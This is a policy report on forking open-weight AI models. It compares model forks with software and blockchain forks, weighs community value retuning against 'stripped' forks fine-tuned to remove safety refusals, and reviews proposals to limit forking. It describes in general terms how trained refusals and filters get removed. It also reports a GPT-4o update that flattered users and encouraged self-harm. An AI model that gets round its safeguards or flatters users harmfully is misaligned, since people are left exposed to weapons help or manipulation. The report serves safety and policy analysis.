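# Forking Aligned AI Models: Value Pluralism and the Removal of Safeguards

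## What it means to fork software, a blockchain or an AI model

A fork is a copy of a project that someone changes and continues separately from the original. Programmers took the word from a standard for operating systems that lets a running program duplicate itself by calling a function named fork(). The two copies then run independently and can do different work. The word then spread to blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, and later to AI models. In each field, people who disagree with a project's makers can fork it and continue without them, but what they copy and what they can change differ from field to field.

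Disagreements about AI models often concern their behavior, such as which language a model answers in, which topics it avoids and which requests it refuses. Developers try to make models act in line with human intentions and values, a goal researchers call alignment. But people have different values, and one developer's choices affect everyone who uses the model. This has led to interest in pluralistic alignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as an approach that tries to represent and balance the conflicting preferences of different groups. Forking is a cruder way to reach a similar goal, since each group can adjust its own copy of the model. It also lets anyone undo the training that keeps a model from helping with serious crimes.

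### Software: copying source code

To fork a program, someone copies its source code (the human-readable text of the program), edits it and publishes the result, while the original project continues with its own code. Free-software licenses give everyone the right to do this without asking permission. Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, count a project as a fork only if it has a new name, its own branch of the code, parallel infrastructure such as a website and mailing lists, and a developer community separate from the original one. For example, the developers of the office suite LibreOffice split from OpenOffice.org when Oracle took over Sun, because they distrusted the new owner's commercial plans.

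On GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects, "fork" also has a milder, everyday meaning. A programmer who wants to fix a bug in someone else's project makes a personal copy (the fork), fixes the bug there and offers the fix to the project's owners, who can accept or decline it. GitHub's *About forks* calls the original the "upstream repository" and the offer a "pull request". "Upstream" has since become the general word for the project or model a fork came from.

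Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, call these everyday copies social forks and reserve the term hard fork for a copy that its developers continue as an independent project. They found 15,306 hard forks on GitHub, a tiny share of all forks. In June 2019, more than 114,000 projects had over 50 forks each, or well over five million copies in total. But the line between the two kinds is blurry. The researchers interviewed 18 maintainers and learned that many hard forks were not planned as such and grew slowly out of social forks.

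### Blockchains: copying rules and a history

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, without a central operator. Each block of transactions refers to the one before it, and the computers check every new block against a common set of rules. Forking a blockchain means changing those rules.

Developers publish new software and usually name a future block at which the new rules take effect, so that operators have time to install it. Kiffer, Levin and Mislove (2017) explain in *Stick a fork in it* that what happens next depends on the kind of change. A soft fork is backward-compatible, so computers with the old software can stay on the network. A hard fork is incompatible with the old rules, so computers that have not upgraded reject the new blocks. If everyone upgrades, a single network continues, but if some operators refuse, the network splits in two. The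 two networks share the same history up to the split and have separate histories after it, and anyone who owned coins before the split now owns them on both.

The best-known split followed a theft in June 2016, when an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, a crowdfunding scheme on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $50 million worth of its currency. The following month, most of the network adopted a hard fork that in effect erased the attacker's transactions. A minority held that the rules had worked as written and must stand, so they kept the old history, including the theft, under the name Ethereum Classic. Such lasting splits are rare. Nixo's *Timeline of all Ethereum forks (2014 to present)*, on the project's own website, describes most forks as upgrades that participants agree on ahead of time.

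"Hard fork" therefore means different things in software and blockchains. In software it always produces a second project, while in a blockchain it is an incompatible rule change that may or may not create a second network. The stakes also differ, because a currency is worth little unless other people accept it, whereas a text editor works just as well if nobody else uses it.

### Models: copying weights

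An AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers withhold the training data and code that someone forking the model would need to rebuild it.

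To change how polite or cautious a model is, the forker has to change its numerical weights, because there is no passage to rewrite as a programmer could with source code. People change the weights in several ways.

Fine-tuning is further training on new data. The forker collects examples of the answers the model should give, and training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training. A common variant leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one model, in the simplest case by averaging them.

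Compression, or quantization, stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open models, encourages developers to upload compressed versions for people with limited computing power. Compression may reduce accuracy, but it isn't intended to change how the model behaves, so a compressed copy is a redistribution of the existing model.

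Much of what looks like forking is redistribution. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descend from one another. One family, which descends from IBM's language model Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. Of the eighteen that derive directly from IBM's original, five are fine-tunes and thirteen are compressed copies. A raw count of derived models is therefore a poor measure of disagreement over values, just as a raw count of GitHub forks is a poor measure of how many rival projects exist.

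Labels help only a little in telling forked models apart. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, its guide to documenting a model, lists four relationships between a model and its parent: finetune, adapter, merge and quantized. These describe the technique but not the purpose, so a model adapted for taking medical notes and a model retrained to assist with fraud can both carry the label "finetune".

### Safety training and why nobody can recall weights

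After its first round of training, a model can continue text, and it will continue a dangerous request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it further, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. If raters favor a refusal when someone asks how to build a bomb, the model learns to refuse. Most of the underlying knowledge stays in the weights, but the model becomes less likely to give it out. In this report, "safeguards" means trained behavior of this kind, mainly the refusal of dangerous requests.

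The same stage of training also gives a model its tone, its manners and its caution about politics. Training puts values and safeguards into the weights by the same method, and later training can alter both. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken safeguards.

Companies that run models on their own servers add protections around them, such as filters that screen requests and answers. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without these protections, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such filters trivial to disable in that case. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable those.

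A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall the model, as two OpenAI releases from 2025 show. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model that ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It later released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies already on other people's machines, which run without any connection to the company. A hosting site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined user needs only one surviving copy.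 A company that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later, but it cannot undo the release.

### Which changes alter values and which remove safeguards

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model that answers mostly in English, declines to discuss a massacre that the developer's home government does not want mentioned, and refuses to help anyone build weapons. Three groups download the model, and each fine-tunes its own copy.

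A value-retuned fork is a model fork that reflects another community's values, language or political judgments. For example, a group that speaks a minority language might train its copy to answer in that language, use the respectful forms of address that older speakers expect, and soften advice that its members would find rude. The fork still refuses every dangerous request that the original model refused.

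Another group wants the model to talk about the massacre. Its fork is also value-retuned, even though it removes a refusal, because the refusal protected a government from embarrassment and nobody comes to serious harm when a reader learns what happened. A simple count of refusals would wrongly suggest a loss of safety. The government would no doubt defend the silence as a matter of public order, so the classification depends on a judgment about what counts as serious harm. The classification would also change if the new answers went beyond history and urged readers to attack someone.

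The last group trains its copy to answer requests for help with weapons. This is a stripped fork, one whose makers deliberately removed its safeguards. They may say that they have values too, such as freedom of information. But a weapon made with the fork's help would harm people who had no say in the fork, whereas speakers of a minority language who choose their own model's manners live with the results themselves.

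The importance of a lost refusal therefore depends on what harm it prevented, and to whom. One fork can make several of these changes at once. Someone who wants the political answers and trains the model to stop refusing altogether will get the weapons answers too, and the result is a stripped fork whatever the motive. A fork whose safeguards eroded during language training is not a stripped fork, because nobody removed them on purpose, but it may be just as dangerous to use.

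Sexual content is one of the subjects that are hard to sort even with that test. Communities differ widely over erotic fiction for adults, and Hugging Face treats unsuitable material as a question of audience, letting uploaders add a "not-for-all-audiences" tag that makes visitors click through a notice. Yet a model that will produce anything sexual may also produce sexual material about children or about real people who never consented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

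Refusing to give drug advice can itself do harm. A person who is going to take two substances anyway is safer knowing that the combination can kill. The same information could also help a poisoner, and a drug that is legal in one country can bring a prison sentence in another. If a fork answers such questions, a list of its answers may not show whether it reflects a community's considered view of public health or whether its makers simply removed every refusal they found.

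Security research is harder still. In penetration testing, experts attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Defenders have good reason to want an open-weight model for this work, because they can run it on their own machines and depend less on a few outside companies, as Tse and colleagues note. But attack and defense skills overlap closely. The owner's permission distinguishes a tester from a criminal, and a technical question doesn't show whether the owner has given it. A company that serves a closed model can at least check who its customers are, while nobody checks who uses a downloaded copy.

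### The question and what it turns on

The freedom to copy, retrain and republish AI models may give different communities models that serve them well, or it may mostly spread variants without safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that releasing some models' weights might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might hinder science or concentrate a great deal of power. The same download can be used to make forks with different values and forks without safeguards. Whether this freedom is beneficial therefore depends on how much people make and use each kind, how much good or harm follows, and whether a community can have its own model without everyone gaining access to one without safeguards.

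Much depends on whether fine-tuning can change a model's language, manners and politics while leaving its refusals of dangerous requests in place. If it cannot, even well-meant forks make models less safe. It is uncertain how much danger a fork without safeguards adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk, and it can grow as open-weight models improve. These models tend to trail the best closed models by only several months. It also matters whether anyone can influence a fork after release, through license terms, community disapproval, the rules of hosting sites or the law. Software and blockchains offer a longer record of such influence, but the comparison is imperfect because a failed software fork mostly harms its own developers and users, while a model without safeguards can hurt people who never used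 it.

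## The case for letting communities fork and retune models

### Hartford's argument

Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes forks with their safeguards removed, made a blunt early argument for forking in his essay *Uncensored Models* (2023). He accepts that a public chatbot should refuse to explain how to make bombs or drugs, and that such refusals protect the company behind it. But he objects to the values that come with the refusals. Many open models of the time had learned from ChatGPT's answers, and he thought they had absorbed American popular culture and progressive politics from them. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," he writes, naming Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. He denies that there is a single correct alignment, and sees no reason why it should be OpenAI's even if there were one.

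Hartford also argues that refusals obstruct legitimate work. A novelist may need villains who torture and murder, and a curious person may want to know how a bomb works without wanting to build one. Because he owns his computer, he thinks a model running on it should do what he wants without arguing, as his car and his knife do. Finally, he argues on technical grounds that groups can add their own values only if they start from a model with none built in.

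These reasons support different kinds of fork. A group that wants a model with its own politics needs a value-retuned fork, which can keep every refusal of dangerous requests. The ownership argument also covers dangerous requests, so it would justify a stripped fork too. But it fits private use much better than publication, since owning a knife doesn't entitle anyone to hand out knives to strangers. The technical claim seems doubtful, because a group that wants different manners has no obvious need for a model that will help with weapons.

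A stronger case for forking is that reasonable people disagree about values, that a developer's training settles their disagreements for every user, and that people are treated better when they can leave. This case doesn't rely on the claims about ownership and blank models.

### How one developer's training decides for everyone

People of good will differ over how bluntly a doctor should speak to a dying patient, or how much a grown child owes a parent. These differences don't follow national or party lines neatly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that preferences vary even among people with similar demographic backgrounds. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) cite political philosophers such as Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls to argue that many societies also value this variety for its own sake.

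Training that rewards highly rated answers tends to make a model's answers less varied. Sorensen and colleagues point out that it implicitly fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement among raters as noise. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer and 40 prefer a gentle one. The trained model will tend to be blunt nearly every time, because blunt answers get the higher average rating, and so it won't suit the other 40 raters.

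Sorensen and colleagues compared people's answers to international opinion surveys with those of several models before and after this kind of training. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two groups spread their answers in the same way and grows as the groups diverge. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance rose with training from 0.40 to 0.55 for Japanese respondents and from 0.37 to 0.53 for American respondents. The Japanese and American respondents were only 0.26 apart.

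Training moved this model's answers away from those of both countries, which doesn't fit Hartford's complaint that alignment makes models American. It fits the broader premise better, since earlier studies had found that trained models concentrate on a few answers where human populations give a wider range. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and multiple-choice surveys are a narrow test of how a model treats people in conversation.

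Newer models still differ considerably in their judgments. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, gave ten of them the facts of 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They estimated how heavily the court and each model weighed features such as long delays or a missing lawyer. They then scored each model's weights against the court's, from −1 (opposite pattern) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same pattern). The highest and lowest scores came from two models made by the same company, GPT-5.4-mini (0.84) and GPT-5.4-nano (−0.21). Neither price nor general benchmark results predicted the score. In a separate test, five models judged the same 600 consumer loan applicants, and the share they considered good risks ranged from 5.5 to 68 percent.

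An organization that picks a model therefore also picks a set of priorities, often without knowing it. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that most users have little influence over those priorities, and mention fine-tuning as one of the more demanding ways to gain some.

### Exit, voice and the threat of a fork

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organization that serves people badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. When customers leave, a firm's managers learn that something is wrong but not what. Voice gives them more information, but it takes effort and managers may ignore it. They are less likely to do so when the people complaining could leave.

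Open-source programmers make a similar claim about forks. In *Social and Political Infrastructure*, a chapter of his handbook Producing OSS, Karl Fogel describes the ability to fork as what holds a project's developers together. A fork usually hurts everyone involved, so project leaders compromise to prevent one. On this account, most of the benefit comes from the possibility of a fork rather than from actual forks. Fogel compares a project leader to a queen whose subjects could copy the whole country at any time and move to the copy. She would surely govern differently from a queen whose subjects had to stay.

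Nyman interviewed 11 programmers for *Hackers on Forking* (2014), and all of them considered the right to fork integral to open source. One said that it "reduces tyranny", because a founder who knows that anyone can fork the program can't decide everything alone. But another described how a powerful company might also use the threat of forking, by demanding its way and otherwise leaving with all its developers.

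Users of a closed model have no such exit. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts by 381 accounts that joined the protest on X. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others regarded it as a friend. Relatively few wrote about moving to another service, since for many the companion they had lost existed only as GPT-4o. They protested instead, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

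The loss of choice seems to have made users more likely to protest in terms of rights. Among the posts that called the switch forced or imposed, 52 percent also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Lai treats the difference as suggestive because only 31 posts described the switch as forced or imposed.

The episode is mixed evidence for the argument about forks. Protest worked without users having to leave, so they don't always need a fork to be heard. But they got GPT-4o back only because OpenAI reversed its decision, and the company could withdraw it again. With open weights, they could have kept the model regardless, along with any faults it had. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a later work on the same movement, counts local and self-built models among users' alternatives.

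The threat of a fork probably puts less pressure on a model developer than on the leader of a software project. A software fork can draw away volunteers the project needs. Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model never worked on the original, so its developer loses little when they fork it. Because fine-tuning is cheap, groups also have less reason to argue with the developer instead of forking.

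Forking gives communities independence more reliably than it gives them influence over the original developer. Hirschman worried that leaving can be too easy. When the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, the public school loses its most effective critics. Something similar could happen if the most skilled speakers of a minority language made their own fork and stopped pressing the original developer to improve. Their fork might be excellent, but everyone who stayed with the original would have fewer advocates.

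### Three forms of pluralism, and which of them need separate models

A community that just wants its views to be represented may not need its own model. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a single model can be pluralistic. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable at a given time. When asked about the streets, the model would explain the case for a broad expansion, an expansion with exemptions, and keeping things as they are. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They also allow further restrictions, such as safety rules.

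A steerable model answers a question faithfully from the viewpoint it is given. If a user asks it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, its advice about the streets should follow from that priority.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 percent over the three options, the model should answer in those proportions when asked repeatedly. In symbols, P(y | x, g) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x when it represents population g, and it should match the share of people in g who give that answer.

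Separate models would defeat the purpose of Overton pluralism, since each community would hear mainly its own opinion. Community models can still be useful as components. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system, used another model to summarize the outputs of several community models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give the range of views directly.

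Before a model can match a population's spread of opinion, someone must decide which population to match, and there is no obvious choice for a model meant for the whole world. An average across groups can also hide errors about each group. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80 percent prefer an option and one in which 20 percent do. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50 percent overall. Each group therefore has reason to check the model against its own members' answers, but it can do that with a shared model. Matching the spread of opinion helps researchers who simulate surveys, but it is a poor fit for much everyday use. A patient with chest pain, for example, doesn't want an answer drawn at random from public opinion.

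Steering comes closest to what a value-retuned fork provides. In principle, it lets one model serve many groups, and researchers have worked on making it more efficient. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes Group Preference Optimization, a method that adapts a model to a group from a few examples supplied at the time of use. This reduces developers' need to maintain a separate model for each group.

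None of the three forms, as defined, requires a separate model for each community. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that one model may be unable to satisfy all three at once, because presenting every reasonable view can conflict with matching how common each view is. That might justify a few models for different purposes, but hardly one for every religion and party. If communities need their own forks, it must be because they need control over the model.

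### One steerable model or many forks

The main objection to forking is that one good steerable model could serve everyone. A church or a political party could describe its outlook in plain words, without collecting training data or renting computers. The developer could correct mistakes for all users at once and keep the same safeguards for everyone. Sorensen and colleagues describe a similar idea, customization within a system's guardrails.

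Defenders of forking reply that the owner still sets those bounds. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to decide which viewpoints a model may adopt, and that the choice can be subjective or arbitrary. The same power that lets an owner ban steering a model toward hate speech, which most people would accept, also lets the owner rule out criticism of a government. If training has made the model refuse, users can't override the refusal with instructions. The owner can also change the bounds later or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

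The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is fundamentally a matter of governance. He thinks it is useful to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. The answer depends partly on how affected communities can contest the decisions. LaCroix wants lasting institutions to make this possible, which could mean giving communities a formal say over a shared model's limits. Forking the model is a cruder remedy, but communities can do it without the owner's consent.

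Steering can also fail within the permitted bounds. Weller and Barkett gave each model a description of how the human rights court had weighed its cases. GPT-5.4-nano's similarity to the court rose from −0.21 to about 0.70, and two other models that had matched the court less well also improved significantly. But when given a similar description of a German lender's past policy, none of the five models scored above 0.21, partly because they resisted the weight the lender had given to applicants' sex, marital status and foreign-worker status.

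In the lender's case, the resistance seems good because discrimination law may forbid the policy. The same resistance would hinder an organization whose policy was lawful but unusual. But the result is weak evidence that developers' values block steering, because the models predicted credit risk little better than chance and may just have been bad at the task.

A model can also respond to steering without representing anyone accurately. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model told to answer as a member of some group may fall back on stereotypes. A community that trains its own fork can instead use what its members say, which is an advantage if the people doing the training ask them.

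However, forks also have owners. Hartford says that Christians deserve their model, but he doesn't say which Christians would choose its training data. A Catholic and a Baptist may disagree with each other about as much as either disagrees with OpenAI. Members who dissent can fork the model again if they have the skill, data and computing power, though many won't. The dispute over values continues after retuning, but in a smaller group, where members may find it easier to be heard.

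Some remedies fall between the two positions. A community could fork a model and keep it steerable, with members setting the outer limits together and adjusting the rest individually. For closed models, Lai proposes archives, continued access to old versions and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. These would soften the loss when a company retires a model, but the company would still decide what users may steer its models to do.

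Research has not yet settled how well one shared model can serve different communities. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works published up to October 2026 and found 29 that named both a form of pluralism and a real population to measure it against. Only four of those dealt with presenting the full range of views, and all four treated the population as a whole. None tested whether a model can present the range of opinion within a particular country or subgroup. A community with internal disagreements would want to know this before relying on someone else's model.

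The case for forking is strongest when a model's owner refuses something that a community reasonably wants and that endangers nobody else, such as an honest account of a massacre. If the owner already lets the community steer the model as it needs to, a fork adds work and little freedom. The argument does not justify forks that remove safeguards, because the people they harm cannot opt out.

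## The case for limits on forking

Supporters and critics of forking can agree that a community should have a model that speaks its language and respects its customs. They disagree about what to do when the same published weights let someone else make a model that helps with weapons. One proposal is to withhold the weights of the most dangerous models, so that nobody outside the company could fork them. Another is to let developers publish the weights but require every fork to keep a minimum set of safeguards.

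### Withholding the most dangerous models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that some models will be too risky to release openly, "at least initially". They mean models that could cause serious physical harm or disrupt key functions of society, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They thought the models of 2023 arguably fell short of that level and accepted that open release had done much more good than harm until then.

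The case for limits rests on a difference between ordinary software and AI models. When someone finds a security flaw in open-source software, other programmers can usually fix it, so openness tends to help defenders more than attackers. Flaws in a model take longer to study and are harder to fix, and people who want to misuse the model have good reason to avoid a corrected version. Fine-tuning might also add dangerous abilities, so tests of the original model don't reliably predict what its forks will do.

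Seger and colleagues think developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways. They could release a model in stages, or give outsiders structured access, letting them work with the model while it stays under the developer's control. A community might then send training examples to the developer, which would use them to retune a copy and host it behind its usual filters. The community would get the language and manners it wanted, but the developer could reject the examples or retire the copy, as OpenAI retired GPT-4o, so the community would not have the independence that makes forking attractive. Seger and colleagues also suggest democratic oversight of such decisions, which would answer part of that objection.

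Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, takes a milder position. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) warns that publishing a model with strong hacking skills creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI also values open weights, and it recommends combining several partial protections instead of a ban.

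In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to test and strengthen the safeguards in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks gives defenders little time to prepare. The delay is useful mainly for testing, provided the company is willing to cancel the release if the results are bad.

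### Requiring every fork to keep minimum safeguards

The second proposal would let communities change anything in a model except a minimum set of safeguards. Sorensen and colleagues describe customization within guardrails for a single system, but the idea extends naturally to forks. A Catholic fork and a Baptist fork could disagree about baptism and anything else their makers care about, as long as both refused to help with a biological weapon.

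The list of required refusals would have to be short and specific. Nearly every community condemns mass killing, so a ban on helping with it doesn't interfere with retuning a fork to a community's values. But a government could use a ban on "harmful political content" for censorship.

AISI's position is close to this proposal, because it accepts open release and looks for protections in training, safeguards, auditing and access. Some developers already take voluntary steps in this direction. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model may be weaker at hacking than it would otherwise have been, but it is still strong. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that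 it matched the Anthropic model, which dates from June 2026, in attacks on three simulated computer networks.

Enforcement is the main difficulty. Someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to obey a minimum requirement, even if others who fine-tune models, such as speakers of minority languages, have no reason to break it. The requirement would therefore work only if developers could make the safeguards much harder to remove, or if someone could keep forks that violate it out of circulation.

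Some models also have few safeguards to preserve. The nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Requiring forks to keep upstream safeguards would achieve nothing here, so any minimum standard would have to apply to the original developer first.

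### Why one bad fork might be enough

Both proposals rest on the same asymmetry between the benefits and harms of forking. Suppose 499 communities each make a fork that serves 10,000 people a little better than the original. About five million people benefit, and each new fork adds to the total. If the 500th fork helps one person start an epidemic, the loss could exceed all of those gains, and the safety of the other 499 forks would not prevent it.

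If each of n forks has a probability p of lacking safeguards, and the forks are independent of one another, the probability that at least one lacks them is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 500 forks independently has a 1 percent chance of lacking safeguards, the chance that at least one lacks them is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 percent. On average, five would lack them. With only 69 forks, the chance of at least one failure is about 50 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent with 500 forks, each fork would need a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. A rule could therefore fail even if nearly everyone followed it.

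The independence assumption is doubtful, because forks of one model share its weights and often the same training methods and data. In an extreme case, all 500 forks lose their safeguards if the original has a certain hidden flaw, and none do if it doesn't. If the chance of that flaw is 1 percent, each fork still has a 1 percent chance of failing and the average number of failures is still five, but the chance of at least one failure drops from 99.3 percent to 1 percent.

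In a milder case, all the forkers use the same training recipe, which is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to give each fork a 2 percent chance of failure. The chance of at least one failure is then about 50 percent, which falls in between. Shared causes can make it much less likely that any fork fails, but when failures do occur, they tend to affect many forks at once.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats lost safeguards as accidents. People remove safeguards on purpose, and thousands of such forks already exist. If a model is popular, at least one skilled person almost certainly wants a version without safeguards. This makes a bad fork even more likely than the calculation suggests, but it also weakens the case for restricting community forks, because cutting their number from 500 to 50 wouldn't stop that person. An effective limit would have to apply to the weights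 themselves or make the safeguards harder to remove.

A bad fork is also only the first step toward a catastrophe. Someone who wants to kill many people still has to find the fork, get help from it that was unavailable elsewhere, and do work that a text model can't, such as growing and handling a pathogen. If these later steps together have a one-in-a-million chance of happening once a bad fork exists, it makes little difference to the overall risk whether the chance of a bad fork is 99.3 percent or 50 percent. Nobody knows the probabilities of the later steps well, and most of the disagreement about forking is about them.

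The argument fits biological weapons better than most cybercrime. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so one successful attack may be enough for a disaster. A typical cyberattack hurts a limited number of victims, and the harm adds up across attacks much as the benefits of forks add up across users. For such attacks, it makes sense to compare total harm with total benefit, and a single bad fork isn't enough to decide whether to limit forking.

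### What a fork adds to existing dangers

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) give the strongest reply to the single-bad-fork argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue for judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add to existing dangers. If a stripped fork gives a user information that a search engine would have found in a minute, the answer may be alarming, but the fork has added little danger. By the same reasoning, the first version of a model without safeguards may matter a great deal, but the hundredth adds almost nothing for a person who could have downloaded any of the others.

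*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes a six-step method for assessing the risk added by releasing a model's weights. An analyst specifies the threat, then estimates how large the risk would be and how good the defenses would be without open models. The analyst next gathers evidence of the added risk and assesses how hard it is to defend against. The last step is to state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

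Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that the research couldn't establish the marginal risk. Studies that seemed to contradict each other had often examined different steps. Because the research doesn't show whether the added danger is large or small, the case for limits depends heavily on whether developers must show that a release is safe or critics must show that it is dangerous.

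Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combine automated hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. The agency's officials said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency also judged that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability.

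This partly supports the marginal-risk reply. Attackers exploit old weaknesses, and if open models disappeared, some would switch to resold access. But the NCSC also says that attacks have become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Criminals who can make ten times as many attempts will probably find more victims, even if each attempt uses a familiar method. The agency doesn't separate the effects of open models and resold access, so we can't tell from its report how many attacks would have happened without open weights.

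There is even less evidence about stripped forks. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that attackers use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. CyberScoop reports that in one attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, an AI agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. If the original model's refusals barely hinder an attacker, removing them adds little danger. Most of the added danger then comes from publishing the original model, which a rule aimed only at forks would not address.

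Marginal risk also has a weakness as a basis for policy, because every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose each new open model increases the danger by 5 percent over the one before. Each step looks tolerable, but after 15 releases the danger has more than doubled. Comparing each model with those available at a fixed date, as well as with its predecessor, would show the total increase. Comparisons with closed models also need care, because a closed model's owner can watch for misuse and ban customers.

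Developers can estimate part of the marginal risk before release by testing how dangerous a deliberately altered version of their model could become. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025. It concluded that even the altered version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk in biology and cybersecurity, and didn't substantially advance what open-weight models could already do. Such testing fits Seger and colleagues' recommendation that developers consider how others might modify a model, as well as how it behaves at release. But the developer has a commercial interest in the result, and forkers can keep improving a model for years after the test.

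### What changes as open models improve

Open models now trail the best closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index of abilities. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

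The gap may be wider than such figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, or the training data may contain the questions.

Hacking ability matters more here than general ability, and open models lag further behind closed ones in it. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open model at the time, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 from April and 171 for the best closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. In July, AISI estimated from its own tests that the gap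 was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Open models can become more dangerous even when the gap between them and closed models stays the same. AISI found in December that the gap had broadly held since July, but that open models had become more capable because the closed models they follow had improved too. When a closed model first gains a dangerous ability, defenders have perhaps half a year to prepare before people can download something similar. AISI therefore describes the gap as preparation time, but it helps only if defenders can use the closed models and fix the problems they find.

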